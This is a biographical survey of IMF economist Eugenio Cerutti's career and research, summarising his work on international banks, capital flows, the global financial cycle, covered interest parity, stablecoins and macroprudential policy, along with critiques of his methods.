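# Eugenio Cerutti: the career and research of an IMF economist, from cross-border banking to artificial intelligence

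## Education and posts at the IMF, 1999 to 2026

Eugenio Cerutti is an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Washington. He trained in Córdoba, Argentina, and at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Most of his published work is about international banks, capital flows (cross-border lending and purchases of assets) and the rules governments use to restrain credit booms. He was one of seven authors of an April 2025 IMF paper on how unevenly the gains from artificial intelligence may be spread across countries. By then he had worked in the Fund's research department, on its country teams and in the department that designs its policies.

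The IMF has about 190 member countries. It regularly reviews all their economies and lends to members that run short of foreign currency. The Research Department produces much of the Fund's academic work and the *World Economic Outlook*, its main report on the global economy. The department's director is also the IMF's chief economist, a post that went to Silvana Tenreyro in August 2026, as Andrea Shalal reported for Reuters. Country teams belong mostly to regional departments, such as the Asia and Pacific Department. According to a footnote in the IMF's *Maldives 2021 Article IV Consultation* (2023), a team usually visits the country once a year, collects data, discusses policy with officials and writes a report for the Executive Board, which represents the member countries. The team's leader is called the mission chief. The Strategy, Policy, and Review Department (SPR) works on the policies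 that all these teams apply. It is responsible for the Fund's strategic direction and the design, implementation and evaluation of Fund policies, according to *Ceyla Pazarbasioglu*, the OECD's short biography of a former SPR director. SPR also reviews the teams' work, and one of its officials approves each country report alongside an official from the regional department.

Much of Cerutti's research first appeared as IMF working papers, which have less standing than country reports. The IMF publishes working papers as research in progress to invite comments, and the views in them are their authors' and not necessarily the IMF's. *Stablecoin Shocks* (Cerutti, Firat and colleagues, 2026) includes the usual notice about this at the front.

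### Córdoba, Baltimore and the first jobs in Washington

Cerutti's first degree was a *licenciatura* in economics from the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba. His earliest listed publication is a 1999 article with Hebe de Marega in the journal *Actualidad Económica* on whether a monetary union was feasible for Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. From February to August 2000, he was an economic adviser to the government of Córdoba province, in the unit that coordinated projects partly financed by international institutions.

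He then moved to Johns Hopkins for a master's degree and a doctorate. His IMF staff profile, last updated in September 2016, lists the short jobs he took along the way. He was an intern at the US Congressional Budget Office in the summer of 2002. From September 2003 to January 2004 he was research assistant to Laurence Ball, a Johns Hopkins macroeconomist who works on inflation, unemployment and the lasting damage from recessions, subjects Cerutti returned to a decade later. He then worked as a research assistant in the IMF's Research Department from February to April 2004, and as a consultant in the World Bank's Development Research Group from May to September. His first banking paper, on whether banks expand abroad through branches or subsidiaries, came out as a World Bank working paper in 2005.

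His dissertation, dated October 2005, is titled *Twin Crises and Fixed-Exchange-Rate Regimes: Theory and Related Empirical Studies*. A twin crisis is a banking crisis and a currency crisis that happen together, and a fixed exchange rate makes it easier for one to set off the other. To hold the rate, the central bank has to sell foreign currency to anyone who wants to exchange local currency for it. Depositors who fear for their banks withdraw their money and buy dollars, which drains the central bank's reserves. If the central bank lends to the banks to keep them open, depositors can withdraw that money and buy dollars with it too. Once the peg breaks, banks and companies with dollar debts owe more in local currency, and more banks fail. Argentina went through this while Cerutti was a graduate student. After a run on the banks in 2001, the government gave up the peso's one-to-one peg to the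 dollar in January 2002.

### Country teams and the Research Department, to 2014

Cerutti joined the IMF's permanent staff between late 2004 and mid-2007, probably nearer the start of that period, since he had completed his doctorate by the end of 2005. His published biographies don't include the year he joined, so this range is inferred from other dates. The list of previous jobs in his IMF profile ends in September 2004. His first dated work at the Fund after that is a chapter on natural gas in the papers for Bolivia's 2007 consultation, from June 2007. His first IMF working paper, on which countries take up IMF loans and how to forecast it, followed in July. It is the oldest of his papers in the Fund's series listed on *Eugenio Martin Cerutti*, his page in RePEc, an index of economics research.

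The IMF profile lists him on the teams for Sweden, Turkey, Venezuela, Lithuania, Bolivia and Barbados, but gives no dates. His chapter on Bolivia shows that he worked on that country in 2007. It covers "Dutch disease", in which a boom in resource exports pushes up wages and the exchange rate until other exporters can no longer compete, and he expanded it into a 2008 working paper with Mario Mansilla. Two chapters for Sweden's 2013 consultation, on its banks' links to the global system and on covered bonds (bank debt backed by a pool of mortgages or similar loans), show that he worked on Sweden around that time. His years on the other four teams are unknown.

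He also worked in the Research Department's Macro-Financial Division. The dates of this post are also unpublished, but the order of his posts implies that he held it before June 2014. In 2013 and 2014 he co-wrote chapters for the IMF's consultations with Costa Rica, Guatemala and Colombia on how financial trouble abroad might affect them. Neither of his longer biographies lists these countries among those whose teams he worked on, so he may have contributed as a Research Department specialist in spillovers.

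### Assistant to three chief economists, 2014 to 2019

Cerutti was Assistant to the Director of the Research Department from June 2014 to June 2019. He served under three chief economists, according to VoxChina's undated biography, *Eugenio Cerutti*: Olivier Blanchard until September 2015, Maurice Obstfeld until December 2018, and Gita Gopinath from January 2019. The title still appears on some profile pages, including the IMF's own.

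In this period Cerutti wrote his best-known work outside banking, a 2015 paper with Blanchard and Lawrence Summers, the Harvard economist and former US Treasury secretary. *Inflation and Activity*, written for the European Central Bank's annual forum, examined two puzzles from the 2008 financial crisis. Output in most advanced economies was still far below its old trend years after the recession had ended, and inflation had fallen much less than such high unemployment would normally imply.

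For the first puzzle, they studied 122 recessions in 23 countries over about fifty years. They compared output after each recession with an extension of its earlier trend. Output stayed below that trend after about two-thirds of the recessions, and in roughly half of those cases it also grew more slowly than before, so the gap kept widening.

The recession may itself have caused that pattern, because people out of work lose skills and firms put off investment, an effect economists call hysteresis. Alternatively, something like an oil shock or a banking crisis may have caused both the recession and the weak years after it. Or people may have foreseen slower growth and cut their spending, which brought on the recession. To separate these explanations, the paper looks at recessions that central banks caused deliberately by raising interest rates to bring inflation down. There is no obvious reason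 for a rate rise to lower an economy's long-run capacity, so a lasting loss after one of these recessions points to hysteresis. A substantial share of them did leave output lower, which is decent evidence that hysteresis is real but doesn't show how much of the overall two-thirds it explains. The share also depends on where one draws the trend, since an unsustainable boom just before a recession makes the later shortfall look larger than it was.

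For the second puzzle they estimated Phillips curves, equations that link inflation to unemployment, for 20 countries. Inflation in these equations depends on expected inflation, past inflation, import prices and the gap between actual unemployment and its normal level, and the strength of each link can drift over time. The effect of unemployment on inflation had weakened a great deal, but nearly all of the weakening came before the early 1990s, so the crisis had not broken the relationship. People had also come to expect steady inflation whatever the latest figures were. As a result, high unemployment now went with low inflation, whereas in the 1970s it had gone with *falling* inflation.

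The two results have opposite implications for central banks. If recessions leave permanent scars, a central bank should fight them harder than the standard advice implies. If output is lower because the economy's capacity has shrunk for some other reason, a central bank that follows the same policy will overestimate the slack and cause too much inflation. Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers did not claim to have settled which case is more common.

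The second work is a chapter of the October 2016 *World Economic Outlook*, "Global Trade: What's Behind the Slowdown?", which Cerutti wrote with Aqib Aslam, Emine Boz, Marcos Poplawski-Ribeiro and Petia Topalova. World trade had grown by just over 3 percent a year since 2012, less than half its average pace over the previous three decades. Possible causes included protectionism and companies spreading their production across borders more slowly than before. Cerutti and his co-authors first estimated how much of the slowdown weak demand alone would predict. They gave particular weight to investment, because it had been especially weak and machinery and equipment contain many imported parts. They found that weaker economic activity accounted for up to three-quarters of the fall in trade growth between 2003–07 and 2012–15.

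The team acknowledged that this figure is an upper bound, because slow trade also holds back output and they had attributed the whole relationship to demand. They therefore also used a model in which trade and output affect each other. In that model, changes in the composition of demand explained about 60 percent of the slowdown in the value of imports relative to GDP. The remaining factors, including slower trade liberalisation, new protectionist measures and the levelling-off of international supply chains, had reduced import growth by up to 1¾ percentage points a year. Weak demand was therefore the main cause, but the other causes were large enough to be a concern. The team later turned the chapter into a working paper and then, in 2018, an article in the *IMF Economic Review*.

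Both works list their authors alphabetically, as is common in economics, so the order does not show who did what.

### The Maldives, Indonesia and the move to SPR

After June 2019 Cerutti returned to country work, this time in a senior role. VoxChina lists him as deputy chief of the ASEAN 4 Division, deputy mission chief for Indonesia and the Philippines, and mission chief for the Maldives. In these years he also co-wrote papers related to this work, on Philippine exports, workers leaving farming in the Philippines, and climate change in South Asia.

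Cerutti's Maldives job is the best documented, because it became important when the pandemic closed the country's tourist trade. According to the IMF's *Maldives Request for Disbursement Under the Rapid Credit Facility* (2020), he led the team that met the finance minister and the central bank governor by teleconference from 1 to 5 April 2020. The team finished its report on 16 April, and the Executive Board approved an emergency loan of US$28.9 million on 22 April. The IMF's *Minutes of Executive Board Meeting 20/48-4* (2021) list Cerutti and Vikram Haksar of SPR as the staff responsible for the item. The loan covered about 14 percent of the country's external financing gap, and the IMF hoped other lenders would follow.

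The team forecast that the economy would shrink by 8.1 percent in 2020 and tourist arrivals would fall by 31 percent, assuming that travel restrictions would end in June. The economy actually shrank by 32 percent and arrivals fell by 67 percent. The team had warned of large downside risks, and at the Board meeting two officials from the German director's office pointed out that the judgement on the country's debt depended on a quick recovery. Cerutti also led the next full consultation, from 30 May to 17 June 2021. According to the IMF report on those talks, public debt had risen from 78 to 146 percent of GDP in a single year, mostly because GDP had collapsed, and the team judged the debt to be on an unsustainable path.

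The latest dated document that places Cerutti in the Asia and Pacific Department is the IMF's *Indonesia 2022 Article IV Consultation* (2022), which lists him on the team that Cheng Hoon Lim led from 4 to 24 January 2022. By late June, Tidiane Kinda was leading the IMF's visit to the Maldives, according to Corporate Maldives' *IMF Staff Concludes Visit to the Maldives*, so Cerutti had probably stopped covering that country by then.

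By June 2025 Cerutti was Chief of the Macro-Financial Unit in SPR, the department that reviews the kind of report he used to write. Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry gave him that title when it reprinted *The global impact of AI*, a column by Cerutti, Pascual and colleagues, that month. He must have taken up the post between early 2022 and mid-2025, but the date is not public.

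It is uncertain whether he still runs the unit. The stablecoin paper by Cerutti and colleagues came out under SPR's name in March 2026, which suggests he was still in the department, but the paper lists no job titles and one of its four authors has a university address. His RePEc page still listed him at the IMF in May 2026.

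## Research on international banks and capital flows, 2005 to 2026

In most of his papers on banks and capital flows, Cerutti studies who moves money across borders and what makes them stop. This matters most to emerging markets (middle-income economies such as Brazil, India and Turkey), where a sudden loss of foreign money can cause the currency to fall sharply and leave companies unable to borrow. Over two decades, his focus shifted from Western banks to investment funds, Chinese banks and, most recently, issuers of digital dollars.

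### Western banks before and after 2008

A bank can enter a country by opening a branch or setting up a subsidiary. A branch is part of the parent bank, so the parent is liable for its debts. A subsidiary is a separate local company with its own capital, so the parent can in principle let it fail and lose only what it invested.

In *How banks go abroad*, Cerutti, Dell'Ariccia and Martinez Peria (2005) studied why banks choose branches or subsidiaries when they expand abroad. They compiled a database of the branches and subsidiaries that the 100 largest international banks ran in Latin America and Eastern Europe. Banks tended to choose branches where corporate taxes were high and where the rules on entry, especially by foreign branches, were loose. They tended to choose subsidiaries when they wanted a large retail business. The paper became a journal article in 2007.

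Economic risk, such as a recession or a wave of defaults, favored subsidiaries because they cap the parent's loss. Political risk, such as a government that might seize assets, favored branches because they keep less capital in the country. The sample covers only two regions, both with recent histories of crisis, so risk may have mattered more there than it would elsewhere.

*Foreign Bank Subsidiaries’ Default Risk During the Global Crisis* (Anginer, Cerutti and Martinez Peria, 2014) examines how closely subsidiaries' default risk was tied to that of their parent banks. It covers 93 subsidiaries in 36 developing countries, and the 41 banking groups that owned them, from September 2008 to December 2009. When a parent came closer to default, its subsidiary usually did too. The link was weaker for subsidiaries that had more capital, relied more on local retail deposits and operated more independently.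 All 93 were listed on a stock exchange, unlike most foreign subsidiaries, so the result may not hold for unlisted ones.

International banks also cut their lending abroad sharply after 2008. Weak banks may have pulled back, but borrowers also want fewer loans in a recession, and comparing lending before and after can't separate the two causes. Cerutti and Claessens (2017), in *The Great Cross-Border Bank Deleveraging*, used data on pairs of lending and borrowing countries and controlled for demand. Such data make it possible to compare how banks of different nationalities lent to the same borrowers.

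The banks that cut lending most were largely those that investors had already judged vulnerable, and banks' published accounts were a much poorer guide to the cuts. Banking systems that faced less market discipline responded less to investors' judgments. Cerutti and Stijn Claessens, a frequent co-author who has worked at the IMF, the US Federal Reserve and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), also found that cuts in direct loans from abroad had different causes from cuts by local affiliates. They concluded that banking groups could no longer move money freely among their own parts. The main limitation is that national data combine a country's strong and weak banks.

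### Which countries lose the money

In May 2013, the Federal Reserve hinted that it would slow its bond purchases, and investors pulled money out of almost every emerging market, though some countries suffered much more than others. Economists use the term "push factors" for outside causes of capital flows, such as US interest rates, the supply of dollar credit and investors' appetite for risk. The usual advice to governments was to keep debt low and institutions sound, on the assumption that investors would then not withdraw their money.

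Cerutti, Claessens and Puy (2016), in *Push Factors and Capital Flows to Emerging Markets*, tested that assumption with quarterly data on inflows to 21 advanced economies and 33 emerging markets from 2001 to 2015. They did not choose a push factor in advance. They estimated a common factor, a single unobserved series that captures what different countries' inflows have in common. In simplified form, their model is:

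inflow to country *i* in quarter *t* = β*ᵢ* × common factor in quarter *t* + regional and local causes

The number β*ᵢ* measures how strongly a country's inflows respond when the common factor moves. The estimates showed no factor common to inflows in all 54 countries. Among emerging markets, they showed clear common factors in bank lending and in purchases of bonds and shares, but not in foreign direct investment, where a company builds or buys a business abroad. A one-unit move in the factor for shares changed inflows to Pakistan by about 0.85 of a standard deviation (the typical size of their fluctuations) and inflows to India by 0.65. Inflows to Chile and Israel did not respond significantly.

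They then asked what the countries with high betas had in common. Low public debt, fast growth and the rule of law gave no reliable protection, and who supplied the money mattered more. No statistics record exactly who supplies each country's inflows, so the three economists used the correlation between a country's total inflows and the flows reported by international mutual funds or global banks. Moving that correlation from zero to one raised the predicted beta by 0.5 for shares and by 0.3 for bonds and for bank lending. Countries whose stock markets were easy to trade in were also more exposed, presumably because investors can sell there without driving down the prices they receive.

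Fundamentals still affect how much capital a country receives in normal times. But a well-run country that borrows from lenders who withdraw quickly should expect to lose capital when conditions abroad worsen. In *How do push factors affect capital flows to emerging markets?* (2015), a World Economic Forum article for general readers, the three advised governments to collect better information on who their foreign investors are.

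Two discussants raised serious objections to the 2016 draft at a conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Warnock (2016), in *Discussion of Cerutti Claessens Puy*, criticized the mutual-fund data. The provider estimates what a fund buys in each country, rather than observing it, by dividing the new money savers put into the fund according to its previous holdings. If a fund with 5 percent of its assets in Turkey receives $100 million, the provider records $5 million as going to Turkey, whatever the manager did with the money. Estimated flows to different countries therefore rise and fall together almost automatically. A country whose inflows track these estimates may look sensitive to the common factor for that reason alone, so the test is partly circular.

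The other discussant, a Federal Reserve economist, questioned the title's claim that knowing your lender matters more than fundamentals. Niepmann (2016) pointed out in *Discussion of "Push Factors and Capital Flows to Emerging Markets"* that active stock markets and plentiful credit are signs of financial development, which could equally be called a fundamental. Good fundamentals may also attract the funds and global banks in the first place. When she re-estimated the betas for bank lending from different data, the effect of relying on global banks fell from 0.285 to 0.171 and was no longer statistically significant. Both discussants worried that 33 countries were too few for this kind of analysis.

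*Push factors and capital flows to emerging markets* (Cerutti, Claessens and Puy, 2019), the journal version, states the main result more narrowly. Its abstract links greater sensitivity to push factors with mutual funds, in both shares and bonds, and omits the earlier version's statement about global banks. It also describes as weak the evidence that fundamentals protect a country, a more cautious claim than the one in the paper's full title.

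### How strong is the global financial cycle?

Hélène Rey, an economist at London Business School, argued more broadly in 2013 that asset prices, credit and capital flows rise and fall together around the world in a global financial cycle, which US monetary policy and investors' fear help drive. If she is right, a floating exchange rate does not shield a small country from the cycle. Its government has to restrain capital flows or domestic credit directly, and so gives up some of the benefits of foreign finance.

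Rey had found a large common factor in the prices of about 850 risky assets from many countries. She had also found that capital flows tend to fall when the VIX rises. The VIX measures how much turbulence investors expect in the US stock market, and economists often use it as a gauge of fear.

*How Important is the Global Financial Cycle?* (2017), which Cerutti and Claessens wrote with Andrew Rose of the University of California, Berkeley, examines how much of the movement in capital flows such a cycle explains. They collected quarterly data from 1990 to 2015 for 85 countries, separating inflows from outflows and distinguishing between direct investment, shares, bonds and bank credit. Much of the analysis covers 63 smaller economies, because a country like the United States might itself be the source of the cycle.

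Nobody can observe the cycle directly, so they measured it in two ways. First, they used conditions in the United States and, in some tests, the euro area and Britain: the VIX and its European equivalents, interest rates, growth, exchange rates and the money supply. Second, they extracted common factors from the capital flows themselves. They did this 180 times, varying the period, the group of countries, the type and direction of flow, and the statistical method, so that no single choice could determine the result.

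The measure of success was R², the share of a variable's variation that a statistical model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (unexplained variation ÷ total variation)

They deliberately favoured Rey's side. In the second method, they counted all common movement in countries' flows as part of the financial cycle, although flows can also move together for other reasons, such as a change in oil prices. Even with both methods combined, R² rarely exceeded 0.25, meaning that the cycle explained at most a quarter of the variation in most flows.

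Other results supported this conclusion. The common factors in bond flows to advanced economies and to emerging markets were almost uncorrelated (−0.01), as were those in bank credit. Direct investment was the exception, with a correlation of 0.66. The VIX was also a poor proxy for the cycle. Its correlation with the common factor in direct investment into advanced economies was 0.41, so those inflows tended to be higher when investors were more fearful.

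The dispute is partly about what counts as a large effect. Cerutti and colleagues noted that Rey's own correlations between capital flows and the VIX ranged only from −0.06 to −0.28 before she allowed for other influences. In one of her models, US monetary policy explained about 14 percent of the variation in flows to banks. These figures support the existence of a cycle, but they do not fit easily with her statement that flows are "largely driven by a global factor".

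The estimate of a quarter may not be final, because flows of a single type are erratic and borrowers can replace one type with another. If companies swap foreign bank loans for foreign bonds, both series move while total borrowing stays the same. Cerutti and Gee Hee Hong found this kind of substitution after 2008, mostly among borrowers in advanced economies. Other economists applied factor models to total flows and attributed 40 to 50 percent of the variation to common causes.

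An average over 25 years also gives little weight to the few quarters that governments fear most. Kristin Forbes and Warnock had found that global risk was the most consistent predictor of extreme episodes, in which foreign money floods in or suddenly stops. A global cycle could have little influence in ordinary quarters and still cause most of the damage in a crisis. Cerutti, Claessens and Rose provide strong evidence that a global cycle does not dominate most flows most of the time, but much weaker evidence that it matters little in crises.

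In the BIS's summary of *How important is the Global Financial Cycle?*, Cerutti, Claessens and Rose acknowledged that the cycle might matter more for asset prices or domestic credit than for capital flows. Claessens discussed that possibility in *Reflections on the Global Financial Cycle* (2019), a talk on their joint work. In a 2024 working paper, *The Global Financial Cycle: Quantities versus Prices*, Cerutti and Claessens found that common forces account for considerably more of the movement in prices than in quantities such as capital flows.

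Given that result, both sides could be right, since Rey's best evidence came from prices. If investors everywhere become more fearful at once, share prices can fall in every country without much money crossing a border, because every seller still needs a buyer. Low capital flows therefore don't prove that a country is insulated. Its companies may still face higher borrowing costs when investors in New York become more fearful.

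### When banks leave a profit on the table

Prices can also show that someone has stopped moving money. Covered interest parity is a rule about the cost of borrowing in one currency and converting the money into another. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen, one-year interest rates are 4 percent in dollars and 1 percent in yen, and an investor has $100.

The investor can lend the dollars and finish the year with $104. Or they can buy 10,000 yen, lend them and finish the year with 10,100 yen. In that case, they agree today on the exchange rate for converting the yen back to dollars, called the forward rate. Neither choice involves currency risk, so both should earn the same. They do if the forward rate is 97.12 yen per dollar, because 10,100 ÷ 97.12 is about $104.

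If the forward rate is 96.75 instead, the yen route pays $104.39. A bank could borrow dollars at 4 percent, follow the yen route and keep the extra 39 cents as an apparent profit. Such trades would push the forward rate back towards 97.12. Until it returned to that level, a Japanese company that borrowed yen and swapped them for dollars would in effect pay 4.39 percent for its dollars.

Parity held closely for about three decades before the 2008 crisis. Lasting gaps then opened between the dollar and other major currencies. A popular explanation was new regulation, which made banks hold capital in proportion to their total assets, even for nearly riskless trades. A profit of 0.39 percent might no longer justify the capital required.

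In *Covered Interest Parity Deviations*, a 2019 working paper that the *Journal of International Economics* published in 2021, Cerutti, Maurice Obstfeld and Haonan Zhou tested whether the gaps moved with a range of financial and economic conditions. They found that regulation was only one of several influences, and that the importance of most influences differed between currencies and over time. Some may have been temporary, such as the Federal Reserve raising interest rates while other central banks kept theirs low. Loosening bank rules alone would therefore probably not close the gaps. The evidence consists mainly of associations, though, and financial conditions tend to worsen together, so the effect of any one condition is hard to isolate.

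Cerutti and Zhou extended the work to emerging-market currencies in 2024. Gaps in offshore markets, where international dealers trade, changed with global risk aversion, while gaps in the countries' own markets mostly did not. The same currency can therefore have two prices for future delivery when barriers keep investors from trading in both markets.

### Chinese banks

Chinese banks were expanding while many Western banks were retreating. Cerutti studied the Chinese banks with Catherine Casanova and Swapan-Kumar Pradhan of the BIS, which collects figures on cross-border lending from banks around the world. Their article *Banking across borders: Are Chinese banks different?* (*Journal of Banking & Finance*, 2023) compared Chinese banks with those of other nationalities.

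Chinese banks had become the largest cross-border bank lenders to almost half of emerging and developing economies. Like banks from rich countries, and unlike most others from emerging markets, they lent to many places far from home. Their lending to poorer countries was also correlated with those countries' trade with China. The correlation does not establish whether trade or lending came first, because a bank may follow its exporting customers abroad or lend to foreign buyers to make the exports possible.

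For borrowers, Chinese banks are a third kind of lender, alongside the mutual funds and Western banks studied in the earlier papers. If Chinese lending depends more on trade with China than on investors' fear in New York, it might continue when other lenders withdraw, but a fall in that trade would put it at risk. In 2024 the same three economists examined whether Chinese banks' relationships with these borrowers had changed as political rivalry began to divide the world economy.

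### Bitcoin, payments and stablecoins

In a 2024 working paper, Cerutti, Jiaqian Chen and Martina Hengge, all of the IMF, tried to measure how much money crosses borders in bitcoin without passing through a bank or an investment fund. They used data on transfers on bitcoin's public ledger and on trades that platforms record only in their own books.

Bitcoin flows did not respond to the usual drivers the way other capital flows do. Flows outside the public ledger appeared to be linked to incentives to avoid government restrictions on moving money abroad. The main weakness of any estimate of cross-border bitcoin flows is that researchers have to infer the countries involved, because the ledger records which digital addresses sent and received bitcoin but not where their owners live.

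Cerutti, Hengge and Melih Firat put these new channels in proportion in a 2025 paper on cross-border payments, *A $1 Quadrillion Evolving Market?* A quadrillion dollars is a thousand trillion, several times the world's annual output. Payments can be this much larger than output because the same money changes hands many times, especially when financial institutions trade with one another.

Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers back them with reserves such as cash and US Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. A buyer in Buenos Aires who exchanges pesos for a stablecoin may therefore help finance the US government without opening an account in the United States. The total value of stablecoins grew from less than $5 billion in 2019 to more than $300 billion by October 2025, and Tether and USD Coin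 dominate the market.

In *Stablecoin Shocks*, published in March 2026, Cerutti and colleagues estimated the effect of this demand on US markets. Stablecoins may affect interest rates, but interest rates and general enthusiasm for crypto also affect stablecoins. The economists therefore searched Google News week by week for events that concerned stablecoins specifically, and picked 50 from 2019 to mid-2025, such as the introduction of a US stablecoin bill in February 2025. They left out the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX because it affected the whole crypto industry.

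Since a stablecoin's price barely moves, they measured demand by the change in the combined value of Tether and USD Coin in circulation. It changed by an average of 0.42 percent on event days, up or down, against 0.25 percent on comparison days. They assumed that only stablecoin shocks were larger on event days and that everything else was as turbulent as usual. The effect on an outcome such as a bond yield is then:

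effect = (covariance on event days − covariance on other days) ÷ (variance on event days − variance on other days)

The covariance measures how stablecoin demand and the yield move together, and the variance measures how much stablecoin demand moves. Subtracting the figures for other days removes the background noise if the assumption holds.

A 1 percent rise in stablecoins lowered the yield on three-month Treasury bills by about 0.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on the same day. In a second model that traces effects over time, the one-month yield was down by 1.9 basis points after about 24 weeks. The dollar also weakened by up to 0.09 percent. Lower US yields seem to have affected it more than foreign demand for digital dollars, which might have been expected to strengthen it. This fits the 2025 finding that stablecoins were still small relative to global payments.

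Choosing the 50 events took judgement, and the one-day effect on one-month bills is only weakly significant. A second method that does not depend on the news events gave similar results, which makes the fall in yields more believable. A larger concern is that the estimates may not hold as the market grows, since most of the sample comes from years when stablecoins were much smaller and the US had no dedicated law for them.

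The same news raised the share prices of some companies that had built stablecoin payment systems. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, gained about 1.4 percent for each 1 percent rise in stablecoins, and PayPal about 0.5 percent. Bank shares did not react, even those of the small community banks that depend most on deposits. As of mid-2025, investors apparently did not expect stablecoins to take enough deposits to hurt bank profits.

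## Research on macroprudential policy and housing booms, 2015 to 2026

Governments have little control over the global forces behind capital flows, but they can limit how much their banks lend and how much households borrow. Economists call such limits macroprudential policy when they aim to protect the financial system as a whole. Ordinary bank supervision checks whether each bank is sound, so it can miss a danger that all banks share. For example, mortgages look safe to each lender while house prices are rising. If every lender therefore lends more, they push prices up further and take losses together when prices fall.

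Emerging markets had used macroprudential rules for years. Most rich countries relied on interest rates and the supervision of individual banks until the 2008 crisis, when their governments concluded that these tools were not enough, as Cerutti and two co-authors wrote in a column for VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research.

Few people could say how well the rules worked, because there was no full record of which countries used them. Earlier cross-country studies covered at most 57 countries. Other studies looked closely at one country. In Spain, for example, economists with detailed loan data found that making banks set aside more money in good times to cover losses dampened the credit cycle, although it did not stop the boom. Such studies are better at separating cause from effect, but they can't show whether the same rule would work in other countries.

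### Counting rules in 119 countries

*The Use and Effectiveness of Macroprudential Policies* (2015), by Cerutti, Claessens and Luc Laeven, covers 12 instruments in 119 countries from 2000 to 2013. The three economists started from an IMF survey of 2013 and 2014, in which national authorities reported which rules they had and when they introduced them, and checked the answers against other sources. Laeven was at the European Central Bank by the time the journal version appeared in 2017.

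Their index counts how many of 12 instruments a country has in force each year. A country with a limit on lending to any single borrower and a cap on mortgage size scores 2. If it adds a limit on household debt relative to income, it scores 3. If it later cuts the maximum mortgage from 90 to 60 percent of a home's value, it still scores 3, because the index doesn't measure how strict each instrument is.

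The three economists later used a new survey database from the IMF (2018) to extend the data to 160 countries and to 2017. The table gives the share of country-years in the original data that had each instrument and the share of countries that had it in 2017.

| Instrument | What it does | 2000–13 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration limit | Caps a bank's exposure to one borrower or connected group | 75% | about 80% |
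| Interbank limit | Caps a bank's exposure to other banks | 29% | 31% |
| Reserve requirement | Makes banks hold part of their deposits in reserve | 21% | 18% |
| Loan-to-value cap | Limits a loan relative to the property's value | 21% | 36% |
| Debt-to-income limit | Limits debt relative to the borrower's income | 15% | 29% |
| Leverage ratio | Sets minimum capital relative to a bank's total assets | 15% | 23% |
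| Tax or levy | Taxes financial institutions | 14% | 23% |
| Foreign-currency loan limit | Restricts loans in foreign currency | 14% | 26% |
| Domestic-currency loan limit | Restricts credit growth directly | 12% | 12% |
| Dynamic provisioning | Makes banks set aside more against losses in good times | 9% | 15% |
| Countercyclical buffer | Raises capital requirements in booms | 2% | 1% |
| Surcharge on systemically important institutions | Requires extra capital where a failure would do wide damage | 1% | 40% |

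The average score rose from about 1 in 2000 to almost 2.5 in 2013 and almost 3.5 in 2017. Emerging markets used the most instruments at first, but advanced economies overtook them in 2015 and had 4.25 on average by 2017. Some of that increase came from countries adopting international standards rather than reacting to a boom at home. The clearest example is the surcharge on systemically important institutions, which spread fastest.

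### Less credit, especially in emerging markets

To estimate the effect on lending, Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven used annual data and a model of this form:

credit growth = α × last year's credit growth + β × last year's index + effects of other conditions + country effect

β measures how much credit growth changes with each extra instrument. The other conditions are economic growth, the central bank's interest rate and whether the country is in a banking crisis. The country effect absorbs lasting differences between countries.

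Across all countries, a rise of 1.5 in the index (one standard deviation) was associated with credit growth about 11 percentage points lower. The reduction was about 9 points in developing countries, 8 in emerging markets and 2 in advanced economies, where the result was weakly significant. The reduction was also about twice as large in financially closed economies as in open ones. The economists suspected that borrowers in open, sophisticated financial systems find ways round the rules.

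Caps on mortgages and household debt mostly slowed household borrowing. Limits on foreign-currency loans worked best in emerging markets. Rules aimed at borrowers had no statistically significant effect on house prices.

Cerutti went further in his chapter of the conference volume *New Challenges in Central Banking* (Gnan and Masciandaro, 2017). He suggested that macroprudential rules were on average more powerful than monetary policy, because raising the central bank's interest rate by one point lowered credit growth by only about one point. The comparison is uneven because central banks often raise rates by a point over a year, whereas a rise of 1.5 in the index means introducing one or two new regulations.

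The results for busts are harder to interpret. The 2015 paper concluded that the policies "work less well in busts". In an earlier VoxEU column, the same economists compared the tenth of each country's years with the fastest credit growth and the tenth with the slowest. They found that the rules reduced credit in the fast years and supported it in the slow ones. Banks that build up capital in a boom may be able to keep lending afterwards. But a government facing a bust would normally want to relax its rules, and the index does not record whether it did.

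### Which came first, the rule or the boom?

The main objection to these estimates is that governments don't introduce rules at random. If they act while credit is booming, new rules coincide with fast lending, which hides any restraint the rules impose and makes them look weaker than they are. If they act late, near the peak, lending would have slowed anyway, so the rules look more effective than they are.

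Using last year's index helps a little. The economists also used the generalized method of moments (GMM), which uses a variable's older values to predict its recent changes. The predicted part of a change in the rules can't be a response to this year's surprise in lending, so in principle GMM gives a fairer test. In the slides that Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven (2017) presented in Milan, β is −2.1 with the ordinary method and −7.6 with GMM. A more negative estimate with GMM is to be expected if governments had been tightening during booms.

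The larger number may be unreliable, because it exceeds the separate estimates for advanced economies (−1.4), emerging markets (−5.3) and developing countries (−6.7), although those three groups make up the whole sample. A standard test of whether the older values are suitable predictors also gave a p-value of 1.00 in every GMM regression. Econometricians usually treat such a result as a warning, because the test loses power when a model uses too many past values. Some estimates for individual policy instruments are also implausible, such as a cut of 35 percentage points in credit growth from a limit on lending between banks. The finding that rules slow credit is therefore more credible than any estimate of the size of the effect.

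The other weakness is that the count ignores how strict each measure is. A cap of 95 percent on mortgages and a cap of 60 percent both score 1, even if the first constrains nobody. The authors acknowledged this in the same VoxEU column and pointed to a second database that Cerutti was building with other economists.

### Recording when rules tighten

*Changes in Prudential Policy Instruments* (Cerutti, Correa and colleagues, 2017) presents a database of changes in prudential rules, rather than of which rules existed. Ricardo Correa worked at the US Federal Reserve, Elisabetta Fiorentino at Germany's central bank and Esther Segalla at Austria's. Cerutti and his coauthors built the database for a joint project of fifteen central banks and two international organizations, and central bank staff checked the entries. It covers 64 countries, quarter by quarter, from 2000 to 2014, and includes five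 types of rule: capital requirements, reserve requirements, loan-to-value caps, limits on concentrated exposures and limits on interbank exposures.

A quarter scores +1 if the authorities tightened a rule, −1 if they loosened it and 0 if they left it unchanged. The scores add up to a running total, so a country that tightens its mortgage cap in 2005 and 2010 and loosens it in 2012 ends up at 1. Reserve requirements are easier to measure because they are percentages, so a large change can score more than 1. For China, the running total follows the actual requirement closely.

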